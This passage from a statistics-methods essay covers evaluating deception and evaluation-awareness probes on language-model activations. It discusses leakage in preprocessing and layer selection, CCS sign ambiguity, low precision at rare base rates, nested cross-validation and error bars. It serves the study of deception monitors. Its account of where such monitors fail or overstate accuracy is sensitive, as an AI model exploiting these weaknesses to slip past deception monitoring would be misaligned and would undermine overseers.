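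Several probe studies from 2026 computed their preprocessing from the training data, then applied it to the test data. Zolfaghari fitted the scaler on the training folds only. To test on a second dataset, Zolfaghari trained a probe on the whole first dataset and reused that dataset's scaler unchanged. Yoo and Skapars computed the scaling and the top 100 principal components from a dataset of role-playing scenarios, then applied both to three other deception datasets. Casademunt and colleagues normalised activations using statistics from the training data.

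Preprocessing with the 10,000 unlabelled pool prompts would give much steadier averages and components than using 192 training prompts. The test-fold scores are still valid if the pool contains none of the 240 labelled prompts or rewordings of them.

### When a probe may use the test batch

Some methods are designed to adapt to the inputs they are about to score. A simple one subtracts the average activation of the test batch instead of the training average, which can correct for a shift that affects all new inputs equally. This is legitimate if the same kind of batch will exist in deployment, as when a company reviews each week's 10,000 prompts together and can compute their average before scoring any of them. A monitor that has to judge each prompt as it arrives has no such average, so the test would measure the accuracy of a method the monitor can't use.

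Even if the probe will have a batch to average over when it is used, the batch's class ratio affects its accuracy. For example, a probe might give scores that average 0 for honest prompts and 4 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and use the batch average as its cut-off. In a balanced test fold, the average is 2 and the probe classifies about 98% of each class correctly. If only 1% of the prompts are deceptive, the average is 0.04 and the probe flags 48% of the honest prompts. With a fixed cut-off of 2, it would flag about 2% of them.

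In a fair evaluation, the test batches have about the same size and class ratio as the batches the method will be used on, and the labels are hidden until the method has adapted and made its predictions. The write-up should give the batch size and class ratio, say which steps used the batch, and include the same probe's score without those steps. If the method only works with a batch, readers need to know that before they apply it to single inputs.

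### Contrast-consistent search, a probe trained without labels

The unlabelled inputs can even replace the labelled training data. The best-known method of this kind is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). It turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It centres the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

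[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second part stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. On ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

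This formula doesn't specify which answers are true. If the two probabilities add up to 1, replacing each with one minus its value leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored both the predictions and their opposites on the test set and reported the higher accuracy.

Choosing the sign this way inflates weak results. A probe that guesses at random on 100 independent test examples gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The number right differs from 50 by about 4 on average, and choosing the better sign always turns that difference into a gain, so the expected accuracy is about 54% instead of 50%. With 400 independent examples, it is about 52%. If the 100 examples are instead 25 scenarios with four wordings each, and the probe treats the wordings alike, it is about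 58%. For a probe whose true accuracy is 71%, tested on 400 examples, the choice makes almost no difference because the wrong sign would almost never score higher.

The simple fix is to choose the sign using a few labelled examples that are not used for scoring. If the probe is right 80% of the time, 11 independent examples will identify the correct sign about 99% of the time, but at 55% accuracy they will do so only 63% of the time. Burns and colleagues also describe a method that in principle needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the joined statement in is then the false one.

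Later studies still used labels for this step. Canavan and colleagues chose the direction with the higher AUC. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a forum post comparing eight types of probe, calls some of them unsupervised, but labels determined their sign, according to a footnote added after a reader's question. The post also reports accuracy on two datasets at the cut-off that scored best on the test data. Choosing a sign or cut-off in these ways uses test labels, as does choosing a layer by its test score, which the next section covers.

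A larger problem is that CCS may find something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe predicts that property and has the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a probe, or that a linear one exists, so they also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then scored 50% on whether the review was positive. The other two methods mostly predicted the added word instead, as did CCS from many of its random starting points. When the prompts instead included a character's opinion, the methods predicted that opinion.

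*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains this by noting that centring removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the final word, but that the next most prominent difference need not be truth. Experiments by Canavan and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding a character's agreement to some maths solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points, whereas changing the tense usually changed it by less than 2.

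The class ratio of the unlabelled training data also matters. If every proposed solution is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so centring the two groups separately should also remove the difference between true and false. Canavan and colleagues did find that CCS performed much worse after training only on correct solutions. But training only on incorrect solutions, where the same argument applies, worked about as well as balanced training or better, which they call surprising. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, where there are no labels to reveal them. A probe trained without labels therefore still needs a labelled test set.

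### Why most alarms can be false at 90% accuracy

Burns and colleagues adjusted the language models' own answers so that half the predictions fell in each class, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average. Assuming an even split was reasonable because they had balanced the datasets themselves. On a pool where 1% of the inputs are deceptive, the same rule would flag half of all inputs as deceptive.

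A fixed cut-off avoids that problem, but the class ratio still affects what share of alarms are correct. Consider a probe that detects 90% of deceptive prompts and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest ones. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the class ratio. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts in the pool are deceptive, it flags 90 of them and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%.

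With π for the fraction of deceptive inputs, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

| Deceptive inputs | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.9% |

Balanced accuracy and AUC don't reveal the problem either, because neither depends on the class ratio. If 1% of inputs are deceptive and recall stays at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be right.

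The invented dataset is far too small to measure a 1% false-positive rate, since 1% of its 120 honest prompts is about one prompt. Casademunt and colleagues set their cut-off so that the probe flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary instructions and responses. This put about 100 examples above the cut-off, enough to set it fairly precisely. The examples don't need individual labels if almost all of them are honest, but the 1% rate applies only to similar inputs.

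### Three ways to estimate accuracy on the pool

The most direct way to estimate a probe's accuracy on an unlabelled pool is to label a random sample of it. If the probe classifies 170 of 200 randomly chosen prompts correctly, its estimated accuracy is 85%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. This assumes that the sample is random and the labels are correct, but not that the pool resembles the training data.

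Random sampling is inefficient for rare classes, because 200 prompts would include only about two deceptive ones. Labelling 100 of the 1,080 prompts the probe flagged is a better way to estimate precision. Missed cases are harder to find. In this example, only 10 of the 8,920 prompts the probe didn't flag are deceptive, so a random 100 of them have only about an 11% chance of including one. Measuring recall on a pool like this can therefore require a very large number of labels.

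Reweighting needs few or no new labels, but it assumes more. It gives the labelled test examples different weights so that together they resemble the pool. If only the class ratio differs, we can average the accuracies on the two classes, weighting each by that class's share of the pool. Suppose the accuracy of 0.75 on the invented dataset is the average of 0.80 on deceptive prompts and 0.70 on honest ones. If 1% of the pool's prompts are deceptive, the expected accuracy on the pool is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.70, or about 0.70. This assumes that the probe's accuracy on each class is the same in the pool as in the test set, and that we know the pool's class ratio.

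The same method works for types of input, as in the earlier calculation for a mix of reworded and new requests. If the types are short and long prompts, for example, the method assumes that each type is as difficult in the pool as in the test set. Weighting cannot correct for a type that is missing from the labelled data, so new kinds of data need their own test.

When the types aren't obvious, one can train a classifier to tell labelled inputs from pool inputs and derive the weights from its probabilities. If it is trained on raw activations, with 4,096 numbers per input and a few hundred examples, it will probably separate the two sets perfectly even if they don't differ, which makes the weights useless. Training it on a few simple properties, such as length and topic, is safer.

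Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a cheap judge, such as a language model that labels every prompt in the pool. Let cᵢ be 1 if the probe's prediction for prompt i matches the true label and 0 otherwise, and let jᵢ be the same with the judge's label in place of the true one. With N prompts in the pool and true labels for a random n of them, the estimate is

accuracy ≈ (1/N) Σ_pool jᵢ + (1/n) Σ_sample (cᵢ − jᵢ)

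The first part of the estimate is the probe's accuracy according to the judge. The second corrects for the judge's mistakes, using the labelled prompts. For example, the probe might agree with the judge on 88% of the 10,000 prompts. On 200 labelled prompts, it might match the true label 170 times and the judge's label 178 times. The correction is (170 − 178)/200 = −0.04, so the estimated accuracy is 84%.

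A biased judge does not bias the estimate, because the judge's average error is the same in a random sample as in the pool, apart from chance, and the correction subtracts it. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. If c and j differ on 16 of the 200 prompts, the estimate's standard deviation is about 2.0 points instead of 2.5, the same as labelling about 325 prompts without a judge would give. If they differ on only four, it is about 1 point. A judge that is wrong about 40% of the time would raise it to about 4.5 points, which is worse than using no judge. Multiplying j by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula limits this increase, since a factor of 0 removes the judge from the estimate.

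The method assumes that the labelled prompts are a random sample of the pool, so the original 240 prompts can't be used. The judge must also work the same way on both sets. Adjusting its instructions until it agrees with the 200 true labels would make the correction too small.

Many probe studies compute only the first part of the formula and omit the correction. Yoo and Skapars took their labels from GPT-4o, and Casademunt and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to compare responses with known facts. Accuracy against such labels measures the probe's agreement with the judge model. Checking a random sample of one or two hundred labels by hand would supply the correction.

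## Choosing the layer and settings without using the test fold

Every probe study involves choices that training doesn't settle: which layer and tokens to read, how to combine the tokens, how strong to make the penalty, what type of probe to train and where to put the decision threshold. The example with the invented dataset has 32 layers, three ways of using the tokens (the last one, the average or the maximum), eight penalty strengths and two types of linear probe, which make 1,536 combinations before any choice of threshold.

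A reasonable way to choose the layer and settings is to cross-validate every combination and keep the one with the highest score. However, that score overestimates accuracy on new scenarios, because the combination may have won partly by happening to suit the test examples. This is leakage even if no probe trained on its own test fold, because the test labels influenced the choice of settings.

### What the best of 32 useless layers scores

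Suppose the activations contain no information about the label, and a researcher tests one probe per layer on the same 100 independent examples, 50 from each class. Each probe gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected best accuracy ≈ 0.50 + 2.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60

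A result of "60% at layer 19" could be chance rather than a modest signal at that depth. If the test set were 60 scenarios with four wordings each, and each probe treated a scenario's wordings alike, the best layer would be expected to score about 63% by chance, even though the table has 240 rows.

Scores from different layers aren't independent, however. In most language models, each layer adds something to the activations from the layer below and passes on the sum, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to misclassify the same prompts. Each layer's score is then partly luck that all the layers share and partly luck of its own, and picking the best layer exploits only the second kind. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With 100 test examples and no signal, the expected best accuracies are:

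| Candidates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 55% | 52% |
| 32 | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| 1,536 | 67% | 62% | 55% |

Some pairs of real layers are more correlated than others, so it's better to measure the inflation than to look it up. On the invented dataset, this means shuffling the 60 labels among the scenarios, rerunning the whole search and recording only the best score. The average best score over a few hundred shuffles estimates what the search would reach if the labels were unrelated to the scenarios. All four wordings of a scenario should share a label, and every layer should get the same shuffled labels, because shuffling separately for each layer would remove the correlation between layers and exaggerate the inflation.

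In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009), Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled the class labels in real colon and prostate cancer data, then cross-validated many classifiers on the shuffled data. In a talk about the study, Boulesteix warned that picking a method after seeing its results can introduce a severe bias.

The average best score on shuffled labels is a baseline for judging whether there is any signal. It shouldn't be subtracted from a real score as a correction, because the inflation is usually smaller when there is a real signal. Some layers are then clearly worse than others and can't get the best score by luck, and scores near 100% vary less. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an average difference per task of between 0.001 and 0.019 between the peak score over 12 layers and the score of a layer chosen on other folds.

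### Simulations of tuning on the test folds

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on artificial gene data. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 per class, and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, then tested them on 20,000 new samples.

The true error rate was 50%. The cross-validated error at the best settings averaged 37.8% for a classifier that assigns samples to the nearest class average, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. In over a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon had correctly selected the features inside each fold, so all of the bias came from tuning two settings.

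When they repeated the tuning inside each training set, the estimated error of the first classifier rose to 54.2%. The excess over 50% probably comes from the leave-one-out effect described in the section on balancing the classes. They attribute it to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the reason, because a classifier has a true error of 50% on data with no signal, however many samples it trains on.

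The bias is smaller on larger datasets with a real signal, but it can still change conclusions. Cawley and Talbot, in *Overfitting in Model Selection and Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010), tuned two settings of a kernel classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, either once on all the data before cross-validating or again within each fold. Tuning on all the data gave a lower measured error on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on breast cancer data, where the error rates of three classifiers differed by at most about 0.2 points under a fair evaluation.

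Searching too widely can also make the classifier itself worse. On a heart disease dataset, Cawley and Talbot found that using a separate width setting for each input, instead of one width for all inputs, raised the error on new data from 16.7% to 22.8%, even though the measure that the search was minimising improved. Separate widths include a single shared width as a special case, so a perfect search could never do worse with them. For a probe, this is a reason to try a few well-spaced penalties rather than hundreds of combinations.

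### Nested cross-validation on the invented dataset

The solution is to treat the search as part of training. Nested cross-validation does this by choosing the settings with a second cross-validation inside each training set. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Varma and Simon's version matches a procedure that the statistician Stone had already defined. With 32 layers and eight penalties, there are 256 candidates, and the procedure is:

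1. Use the five balanced folds of 12 scenarios from the original run as the outer folds, and set fold 1 aside.
2. For each candidate, train on three of the other four folds (36 scenarios, or 144 prompts) and score the probe on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each of the four folds serves once as the inner test set, and average the scores.
3. Take the candidate with the highest average and train a new probe with its settings on all 48 scenarios outside fold 1.
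4. Score that probe once on fold 1.
5. Repeat the whole process for folds 2 to 5, and average the five outer scores.

The search may pick layer 14 for one outer fold and layer 17 for another. This is acceptable because the final score estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including any variation in the layer it picks. Since probes from different layers have scores on different scales, the researcher should calculate AUC within each outer fold and average the results, rather than pool the scores. To get a probe to deploy, the researcher runs the search once more on all 60 scenarios, then trains on all 240 prompts with the selected settings.

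Step 2 takes 256 × 4 = 1,024 fits for each outer fold, so the evaluation needs 5 × 1,024 + 5 = 5,125 fits, compared with 1,280 for ordinary cross-validation of the same candidates. Each inner probe can be used twice, because the inner folds are also outer folds. For example, a probe trained on folds 3, 4 and 5 can be scored on fold 2 when fold 1 is the outer test set, and on fold 1 when fold 2 is. This halves the inner fits from 5,120 to 2,560. Even without this reuse, the evaluation and the final search together take about 11 minutes if a fit takes a tenth of a second.

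The inner folds must keep the wordings of a scenario together too. If they don't, the outer score is still valid, because the outer test scenarios play no part in the search. But the search will favour settings that help a probe recognise siblings, such as a weak penalty, and the chosen probe will do worse on new scenarios. Yen's leaky split, which put a useful layer far below chance, would mislead an inner search in the same way. This code groups both levels:

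```python
outer = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=0)
inner = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=4, shuffle=True, random_state=1)
results = []
for train, test in outer.split(acts[0], y, groups):
    def inner_score(setting):
        layer, C = setting
        return cross_val_score(make_probe(C), acts[layer][train], y[train],
                               groups=groups[train], cv=inner).mean()
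    layer, C = max(settings, key=inner_score)
    probe = make_probe(C).fit(acts[layer][train], y[train])
    results.append((layer, C, probe.score(acts[layer][test], y[test])))
```

The procedure creates new inner folds for simplicity, so it can't reuse fits. It also records the layer and penalty chosen for each outer fold, which are worth reporting.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, groups its outer folds but only stratifies its inner ones. It reports AUCs of 0.905 with nested cross-validation and 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation for one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 for another, and concludes that choosing settings did not inflate its results. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the ordinary cross-validation used one fixed setting instead of reporting the best of several. Both differences are also smaller than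 the standard deviation between folds, which was 0.04 to 0.05.

Mehrafarin and Konstas probed activations from models' written reasoning and chose the penalty by nested cross-validation, grouping by question throughout. For each test fold, they compared eight penalties by cross-validation over the other four folds, then trained a probe on all four using the penalty with the highest average AUC.

They saved activations from three late layers and reported results for the middle one instead of searching for the best. For Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layer had an average AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the best layer. For probes tested on other tasks, they chose the penalty without nesting and said so. This is harmless because the other tasks' labels did not influence the choice.

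### Studies that report the winner from the same data

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. They trained one probe per layer of an 80-layer model on each of six datasets, for a total of 480. For each dataset, they picked the layer with the highest AUC on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts, then reported that AUC, which ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 across training datasets.

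As a control, they applied random directions at the chosen layer and got an AUC of 0.517. Because the real probe was the best of 80, a fairer control would apply random directions at all 80 layers and keep the best. Selection is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.829 unless the benchmark is very small, but it could account for a good part of 0.642. The team also tested the probes on other datasets, and those scores aren't biased by the choice of layer.

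Goel and colleagues likewise reported AUCs at the best layer and pooling method for each model. They chose these by the stratified score, then computed the grouped score at the same settings. There is almost no room for inflation when AUCs are above 0.99, but at 0.65 it would be unclear how much of the result was luck.

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes on diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising all of it, to predict whether the program would pass its tests. They kept all attempts at a problem in one fold. However, they chose the layer with the highest AUC and reported that AUC from those same folds, and they list the lack of a separate holdout as a limitation.

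The omission matters for one of their comparisons. On 95 attempts at 19 problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.842, while a simple measure of the model's own confidence had 0.838. The probe's AUC is the highest from many layers, whereas the confidence measure involves no choice of layer, so the lead of 0.004 is not evidence that the probe is better. Miglani and colleagues reasonably conclude that probes offer no consistent advantage over confidence.

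They also repeated the choice of layer on shuffled labels, which corrects for part of the inflation. However, they shuffled the labels against the existing probe scores without retraining the probes. Scores from different folds depend on overlapping training data, and only retraining reproduces the extra variation this causes. They therefore do not claim significance, and they say that a proper test would retrain the probes.

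The choice of settings can decide a comparison even when nobody reports an inflated best score. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts a signal into a model's activations and checks whether a probe, or the model itself, can locate it. With both at the same setting, the probe was right 83.1% of the time and the model 37.7%. At the best setting for the model's answers, the model reached 89.6%. The paper discloses that its main setting was chosen after the results of the full sweep were known. For the sweep itself, settings were chosen separately for the probe and the model on two random seeds and scored on a third, which is a fairer comparison.

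### Would the same choice win again?

If the chosen option is really better than the others, it should also perform best on fresh data. Natarajan and colleagues tested this for 16 deception probes, each trained with a pair of instructions about a different type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They split each of ten evaluation datasets in half at random, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other, repeating this with ten seeds. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. The correlation between the two halves' rankings averaged 0.69.

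This method thus picks the best probe much more often than random choice would, but less than half the time. Results also varied widely between datasets. On one, the same probe scored highest on both halves for all ten seeds, while on another, where every probe did poorly, the correlation between rankings was only 0.20. Picking a probe other than the best needn't lower accuracy much, since some of the 16 probes give nearly the same scores.

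This test is relevant to their headline result. Picking the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset, using that dataset's own labels, raised the average AUC by 0.108 over a standard probe. Picking one probe for all datasets, using 150 examples held out of the evaluation, raised it by 0.032. Part of the difference comes from matching probes to types of deception and part from choosing on the test data. The split-half ranks show that matching has a real effect. To measure the effect of choosing on the test data, one would compare the best probe's AUC on the half used to choose it with its AUC on the other half.

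The best layer is often less stable than the best probe's score. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) repeatedly resampled the data and recorded which layer scored highest. The 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32 in a model with 34 layers, and from 9 to 61 in one with 62. The best probes had AUCs of at least 0.998, so the scores of many layers were probably almost tied. When layers are this close, choosing the best one barely inflates the score, but the position of the peak doesn't show where the model represents deception. When Miglani and colleagues recomputed their curves, the peak also moved to another layer in five of six models.

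### Cheaper alternatives, and when nesting isn't worth it

Fixing the layer before seeing any results removes the bias. The layer can come from earlier work on the same model, or from a rule such as "halfway through", but it may turn out to be a poor choice. Hai and Li found that scanning the layers of each model raised AUC by up to 6 points, and that the last layer was a poor choice whenever scores were not already near the maximum. But in Natarajan and colleagues' data, the choice among three layers explained only 2.7% of the variance in AUC, while the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6%. It makes sense to search over whichever setting affects AUC most.

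If the final test uses separate data, ordinary cross-validation on the training set is enough to choose the layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers this way, keeping paired examples in the same fold, and does not use the evaluation datasets to choose between them. To save time, the comparison uses a probe whose direction is the difference between the two class averages, which needs no iterative training.

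A separate development set also works if it has enough independent examples of each class. *PRISM* (2026) chose layers on 2,560 responses from each of three models. For one model, only two responses were unsafe, both from the same family of scenarios. Recall on the unsafe class could depend on only two predictions, so the large total did little to help rank the layers. Setting aside 12 of the 60 invented scenarios would provide six of each class, which is also very few for choosing among 32 layers.

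*Character Information in Language Models* uses a shortcut that needs no inner fits. It divides the data into three folds and, for each test fold, picks the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two. If those accuracies come from the same three-fold run, as the description suggests, the probes that produced them were trained partly on the test fold, so some leakage remains. For a simple linear probe with far more dimensions than examples and no signal, the shortcut would remove only about half of the inflation. It is better than reporting the peak accuracy across layers, but full nesting is safer when the signal is weak.

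Any of these methods should be accompanied by the score at every layer, which takes no extra work to show. A broad plateau at 0.75 is more convincing than a single layer at 0.75 between neighbours at 0.60. However, showing every layer doesn't remove the upward bias in the highest score, and readers will tend to remember that score.

Nesting matters little when there are few candidates or when the score is used only to choose between them. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which concerns predictions about chemical compounds, notes that the bias may be negligible when comparing only a few stable models. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tried 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation generally picked an algorithm about as good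 as nested cross-validation did, as long as the algorithms had few settings to tune. This supports skipping nesting when choosing a probe but not when reporting its accuracy, because the winner's score from ordinary cross-validation is still biased.

For logistic regression on saved activations, nesting takes so little compute that there is seldom a reason to skip it. It takes much more when the probes are small neural networks or when each candidate requires running the language model again. Nesting also can't protect the accuracy estimate if a researcher sees a disappointing outer score, adds more layers or penalties to the search, and reruns everything. Baygin and colleagues point out that data become development data once a result from them influences another decision.

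### Why a threshold needs its own data

Choosing a decision threshold is another search, with one candidate for every gap between neighbouring scores. Suppose a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels of 100 independent test prompts, 50 deceptive and 50 honest. A threshold of 0 gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on average, while the threshold that works best on those prompts gives about 56%. If the researcher chooses a new threshold on each test fold of 12 scenarios, and the probe scores the four wordings alike, the average rises to about 64%.

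A threshold chosen to give a particular false-alarm rate has the same problem. Placing it just above the highest score among 30 honest scenarios gives no false alarms on those 30. On new honest scenarios, the false-alarm rate would average about 3% and would exceed 5% about one time in five.

The researcher can't use the training scores to set the threshold either, because the probe separates its training prompts so well that a wide range of thresholds would classify them perfectly. After choosing the layer and penalty, the researcher instead sets the threshold on the inner out-of-fold scores of the 48 training scenarios, retrains the probe on all 48, and applies the probe and threshold to the outer test fold. The retrained probe may produce slightly larger or smaller scores than the inner probes, and the test accuracy should reflect any errors this causes.

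Nguyen and colleagues chose their threshold on the same benchmark they had used to choose their layers, then kept it fixed for the other datasets. They chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, which is equivalent to maximising balanced accuracy. Accuracy on the benchmark is therefore too high, but accuracy on the other datasets is a fair test of the probe and threshold together. If accuracy on a new dataset is low but AUC is high, the probe still ranks prompts well and only the threshold does not transfer. Labelled examples from that dataset can be used to reset the threshold, but different examples are then needed to test it.

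## Error bars and significance tests with a few hundred examples

Even a score that involved no search over settings is uncertain, because another sample of test examples would have given a different one. The standard error measures this uncertainty as the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one. For a finished probe with accuracy p on n new, independent examples, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

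If the probe gets 80 of 100 examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so the result is 80% plus or minus 8 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

The formula fails near 100%, because a probe that makes no mistakes gets an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Jalal-Kamali used for the rates at which models gave each type of reply, avoids this. There, 100 out of 100 gave an interval from 96% to 100%, while 12 out of 12 would give one from 76% to 100%.

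### How many independent examples 240 prompts are worth

If the 240 prompts were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. But the probe tends to get the different wordings of a scenario all right or all wrong, so the margin for the invented dataset is wider.

Let m be the number of wordings per scenario, and let ρ be the correlation between getting one wording right and getting another wording of the same scenario right. The variance of the number of correct answers in a scenario is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

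m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 240 prompts have an effective sample size of 96 and the margin is 8 points.

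At an accuracy of 80%, ρ = 0.5 means that if the probe gets one wording right, it has a 90% chance of getting another right, and if it gets the first one wrong, the chance is 40%. If the probe always got all four wordings right or all four wrong, ρ would be 1, the effective sample size would be 60 and the margin would be 10 points.

One can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ by computing the probe's accuracy on each scenario, taking the standard deviation of those 60 accuracies and dividing it by √60. In this example the standard deviation would be about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points, the same as the formula.

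### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

In the original five-fold run, the accuracies had a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.061. Researchers often report such a result as "0.75 ± 0.06", or divide the standard deviation by √5 to get a standard error of 2.7 points. The grouped formula with ρ = 0.5 gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the same accuracy.

Five fold scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the estimate is typically off by about a third. A larger problem is that the folds aren't independent. Any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training scenarios, so a few misleading scenarios can lower most of the fold scores together. The spread across folds doesn't include any error that the scores share.

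Bates and colleagues write out the full variance for n independent examples in k folds. Let a₁ be the variance of the error on one example, a₂ the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between examples in different folds. The variance of the cross-validated average is then

a₁/n + (n/k − 1) a₂/n + (1 − 1/k) a₃

The binomial formula includes only the first of the three quantities. With 100 examples in five folds, their weights are 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, so even a small covariance can greatly change the variance. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance would be 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99 times the binomial value, which is the design effect with the whole dataset treated as one group.

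Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single cross-validation run cannot give an estimate of the variance of cross-validated accuracy that is unbiased for every data distribution. This is because an error shared across examples shifts the average without increasing the spread between examples, and a single run gives only one average. The theorem does not rule out estimates that rely on extra assumptions or a different procedure.

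Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of them relevant, and trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. The usual 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring that down to 10%. Probes typically use an L2 penalty, which usually makes a classifier more stable, so their intervals may need less widening.

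Their remedy runs cross-validation many times inside subsets of the data and uses the results to estimate the mean squared error (MSE) of the cross-validated estimate. The interval is

(average error over many splits − estimated bias) ± z √MSE

where z is 1.96 for 95% coverage. The bias comes from training on less than the full dataset. Bates and colleagues call the method nested cross-validation, but its purpose is to measure uncertainty, not to choose settings. In many of their experiments, the intervals covered the true error about as often as they should. On the invented dataset, every split would have to keep whole scenarios together.

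The interval is for the error of the one model trained on the available data, even though cross-validation better estimates the average error over many training sets. They chose this target because they knew how to estimate the mean squared error for it. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validated estimate is independent of that model's error. Cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes would therefore be just as informative about the first model's error.

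Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the size of the errors directly. In 1,000 simulations for each sample size, Varoquaux cross-validated a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75% and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The table gives the margins that contained 90% of the errors, next to the margins calculated from the spread across folds:

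| Examples | Leave-one-out, from spread | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, from spread | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Repeating the split improved the estimate slightly but made the calculated margin much worse, because the calculation treats 50 overlapping splits as 50 independent experiments. As a rule of thumb, Varoquaux suggests expecting errors of about 15, 10, 6 and 3 points at the four sample sizes, and more if the examples are related. The binomial formula gives about 7 points for 100 examples.

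Varoquaux also repeated the simulation with a classifier that used the true rule and needed no training. The errors were very similar, so most of the uncertainty came from having few test examples, which choosing different folds cannot fix.

### A null distribution for AUC

To claim that a probe has found any signal, a researcher has to compare its score with the null distribution, meaning the scores that the same procedure produces when labels and activations are unrelated. For AUC there is an exact formula in a simple case. If a fixed probe scores n₊ positive and n₋ negative test examples, and the scores have no ties and nothing to do with the labels, every ordering of the labels is equally likely. The AUC then averages 0.5, with variance

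σ₀² = (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)

Cross-validation violates the formula's assumption of a fixed probe, because each out-of-fold score depends on the labels in the other folds. Hai and Li therefore measured how well the formula works in practice. They generated random features unrelated to the labels and ran their whole protocol on them: five grouped folds, logistic regression with a fixed penalty, and five seeds, each dividing the same data differently. They pooled the out-of-fold scores for each seed, averaged the five AUCs and tested whether the mean was significantly above 0.5. They did this 1,000 times for most combinations of sample size, number of features and share of informative sentences, and 400 times for those with 768 features.

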